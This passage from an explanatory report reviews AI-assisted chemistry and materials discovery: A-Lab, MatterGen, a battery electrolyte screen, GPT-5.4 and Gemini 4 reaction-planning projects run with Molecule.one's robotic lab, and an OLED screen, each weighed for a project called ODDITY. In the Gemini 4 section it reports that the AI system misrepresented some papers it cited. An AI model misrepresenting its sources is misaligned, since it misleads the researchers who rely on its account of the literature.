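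Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, answered early criticism in December 2023. He agreed that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the A-Lab had, but said the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* has since corrected the paper, and the count is now 36 of 57 targets, the same figures as in Syzov (2026), *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*. A 63% success rate is still respectable for a robot working without tested recipes, but it measures how often the A-Lab made its target, not whether the target was new.

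The same difficulty arose in 2025, when Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a generative model for crystals. They used it to propose very stiff materials and made one of them, a tantalum chromium oxide. Its measured stiffness was 169 gigapascals, below the target of 200. The product was disordered, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that other researchers had described the disordered form in 1972.

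Another Microsoft search has come closer to practical use. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened about 32 million candidate battery electrolytes, narrowed them to 18, and by early 2024 had made a family of chlorides containing sodium, lithium and yttrium. One of them worked in a small test battery. The battery is still a prototype, but the team could identify exactly what it had made and what the material was for.

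### General AI models that plan reactions

In the searches above, people decided what to look for and which kinds of reaction to use. Two 2026 projects let general-purpose AI models make some of those decisions. Both paired a model with Maria, an AI system connected to a robotic laboratory at the company Molecule.one. They looked for better reactions instead of better materials, which is relevant to ODDITY because it needs one reaction that works with thousands of blocks.

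The first project used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues report its results in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*. In a Chan–Lam coupling, a copper catalyst joins a nitrogen atom in one block to the carbon atom that carries a boron group in another. The reaction usually works poorly with primary sulfonamides, a group common in drugs, because their nitrogen reacts slowly and the boron block breaks down in the meantime. The AI system suggested adding a mild oxidant, and one called TEMPO helped.

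Maria tested 12 sulfonamides with eight boron blocks, or 96 pairs, under 53 sets of conditions. After these 5,088 reactions, a second round of 4,992 refined the recipe. The mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the number of pairs with a yield above 30% rose from 15 (15.6%) to 36 (37.5%). The recipe is a solid improvement, but the reaction is still difficult, with the other 60 pairs yielding 30% or less.

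Chemists then repeated 14 pairs by hand on a larger scale, and TEMPO gave more product in 11 of them. In one set of ten, it helped with all seven electron-poor boron blocks but only one of the three electron-rich ones. Chemists working with ODDITY's kit could see a similar difference, since a semiconductor needs both blocks that attract electrons and blocks that give them up.

In OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), scientists wrote the prompts, and GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists read the highest-ranked ones and chose four to test. They also corrected the experimental plans, for example by ruling out a solvent that might react with some of the oxidants. They prepared the chemicals and equipment and confirmed the results by hand. The starting conditions came from 3,904 reactions that other researchers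 had run earlier.

Of the other three proposals, Maria's experiments supported two and disproved one. Three out of four is a high rate, but these were the few proposals selected by both the model's ranking and the chemists. The project took three months, and OpenAI said the next test was replication by independent laboratories.

Jastrzębski, Molecule.one's project leader, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that GPT-5.4 at first rated TEMPO as unlikely to raise yields and proposed including it to learn about the mechanism. He thinks the system would probably have dropped it if experiments had been scarcer. He also found the model's chemical reasoning unclear or simplistic in places. If his account is right, the discovery owed as much to having plenty of experiments as to good prediction.

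The second project, with Google DeepMind, used Gemini 4 and took 31 days. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* lists the project's preprint as *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*. The process starts from amines and aldehydes, the same kinds of building blocks that form imines. In a single vessel, it links them through nitrogen and then removes the nitrogen atom, leaving a direct bond between two carbon atoms.

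According to Syzov's timeline, the project began on 2 October 2026 with some guidance from the researchers, including a request for a one-vessel process. Within three days the AI system had an idea and a detailed plan. It designed 384 experiments, which chemists adjusted and robots ran in mid-October. Almost all of them failed. Chemists analysed the products and found that two ingredients present in nearly every experiment were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI system had noticed.

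One experiment that left out the troublesome ingredient worked. After a few trials by hand, the chemists told the system to replace that ingredient, and 37 of the next 96 experiments succeeded. In a later run, six of seven one-vessel reactions succeeded. The researchers also reported that the AI system misrepresented some of the papers it cited.

The AI system did most of the planning, but people rescued the project. A cheaper pilot run of ten experiments might also have helped. The bad combination was in nearly every experiment, so the pilot would almost certainly have failed in the same way and prompted the same investigation. ODDITY could face this risk on a larger scale, since one unsuitable solvent or catalyst could spoil a whole week's molecules.

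Most of the products do not appear in two large commercial catalogues of make-on-demand molecules, according to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*. A new reaction can therefore extend a library by joining existing building blocks in a different way.

Nitrogen deletion would turn a reversible link into a very durable one, as ODDITY's lock must, but in its usual form it leaves a single bond between two saturated carbon atoms. That bond blocks the electrons' path, just as adding hydrogen to an imine does. The method used to find the reaction is more useful to ODDITY than the reaction itself. An AI system could test catalysts and solvents for a reversible coupling on 96 well-chosen pairs of blocks, as Maria did, before the team commits to a kit.

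The standard for success would have to be higher than in drug chemistry, where a chemist who needs a few milligrams can often accept a 30% yield and purify the product. Three links with a 30% yield each would leave 2.7% of the possible product, along with a lot of similar material that could trap charges in a film.

### How organic films differ

ODDITY should mostly avoid the A-Lab's problem. Covalent bonds hold each atom of an organic molecule in place, so elements don't swap positions in the oven. Chemists can usually confirm the structure from a few milligrams with nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how the atoms are connected, and mass spectrometry, which measures the molecule's mass. Almost every three-block combination from a large kit will be new, so a count of new molecules would tell us very little. ODDITY's molecules should instead be judged on utility, as Cheetham and Seshadri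 demand.

Disorder is again a problem when the molecules form a film. Their packing depends on how each laboratory makes the film, and X-rays show only average distances if the film is glassy, so it may be impossible to determine exactly which structure the team made. Replication by another laboratory therefore matters more for a film than for a drug-like molecule.

A search for new porous crystals stopped before this stage. Metal–organic frameworks consist of metal ions joined by organic linkers, and chemists want to use some of them to collect water from air. *Some assembly required, with machine learning* (Shaffer, 2026) describes how Zhiling Zheng's group at Washington University in St. Louis trained language models on about 4,000 published changes to linkers. AI agents then found ten new frameworks that performed better in simulations than the best aluminium-based materials. Zheng says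 that AI is already good at predicting structures, but that most chemists care more about making them.

An older search for molecules to use in organic films was more encouraging. In 2016 Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues at Harvard, with partners at MIT and Samsung, searched 1.6 million molecules for emitters to use in organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), the devices that produce the light in many phone screens. They built the library by combining fragments, then ran quantum calculations on more than 400,000 molecules that a learned model helped choose. Chemists voted on the best candidates, and the team made only a handful. The best device turned 22% of the electrons passing through it into photons that left the device, which was competitive at the time.

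The chemists' vote is worth copying. After the computer had rejected most of the library, experienced chemists could spot molecules that would be unstable or awkward to make, which the calculations did not cover. In ODDITY, chemists could look for solubility or packing problems that a model has missed.

Kyulux, a Japanese company that develops OLED materials, licensed the Harvard group's screening software in 2016. The licence doesn't show that any molecules from that year's OLED study were used in a display. The search selected for colour and efficiency, but a commercial emitter also has to stay bright and keep its colour for thousands of hours.
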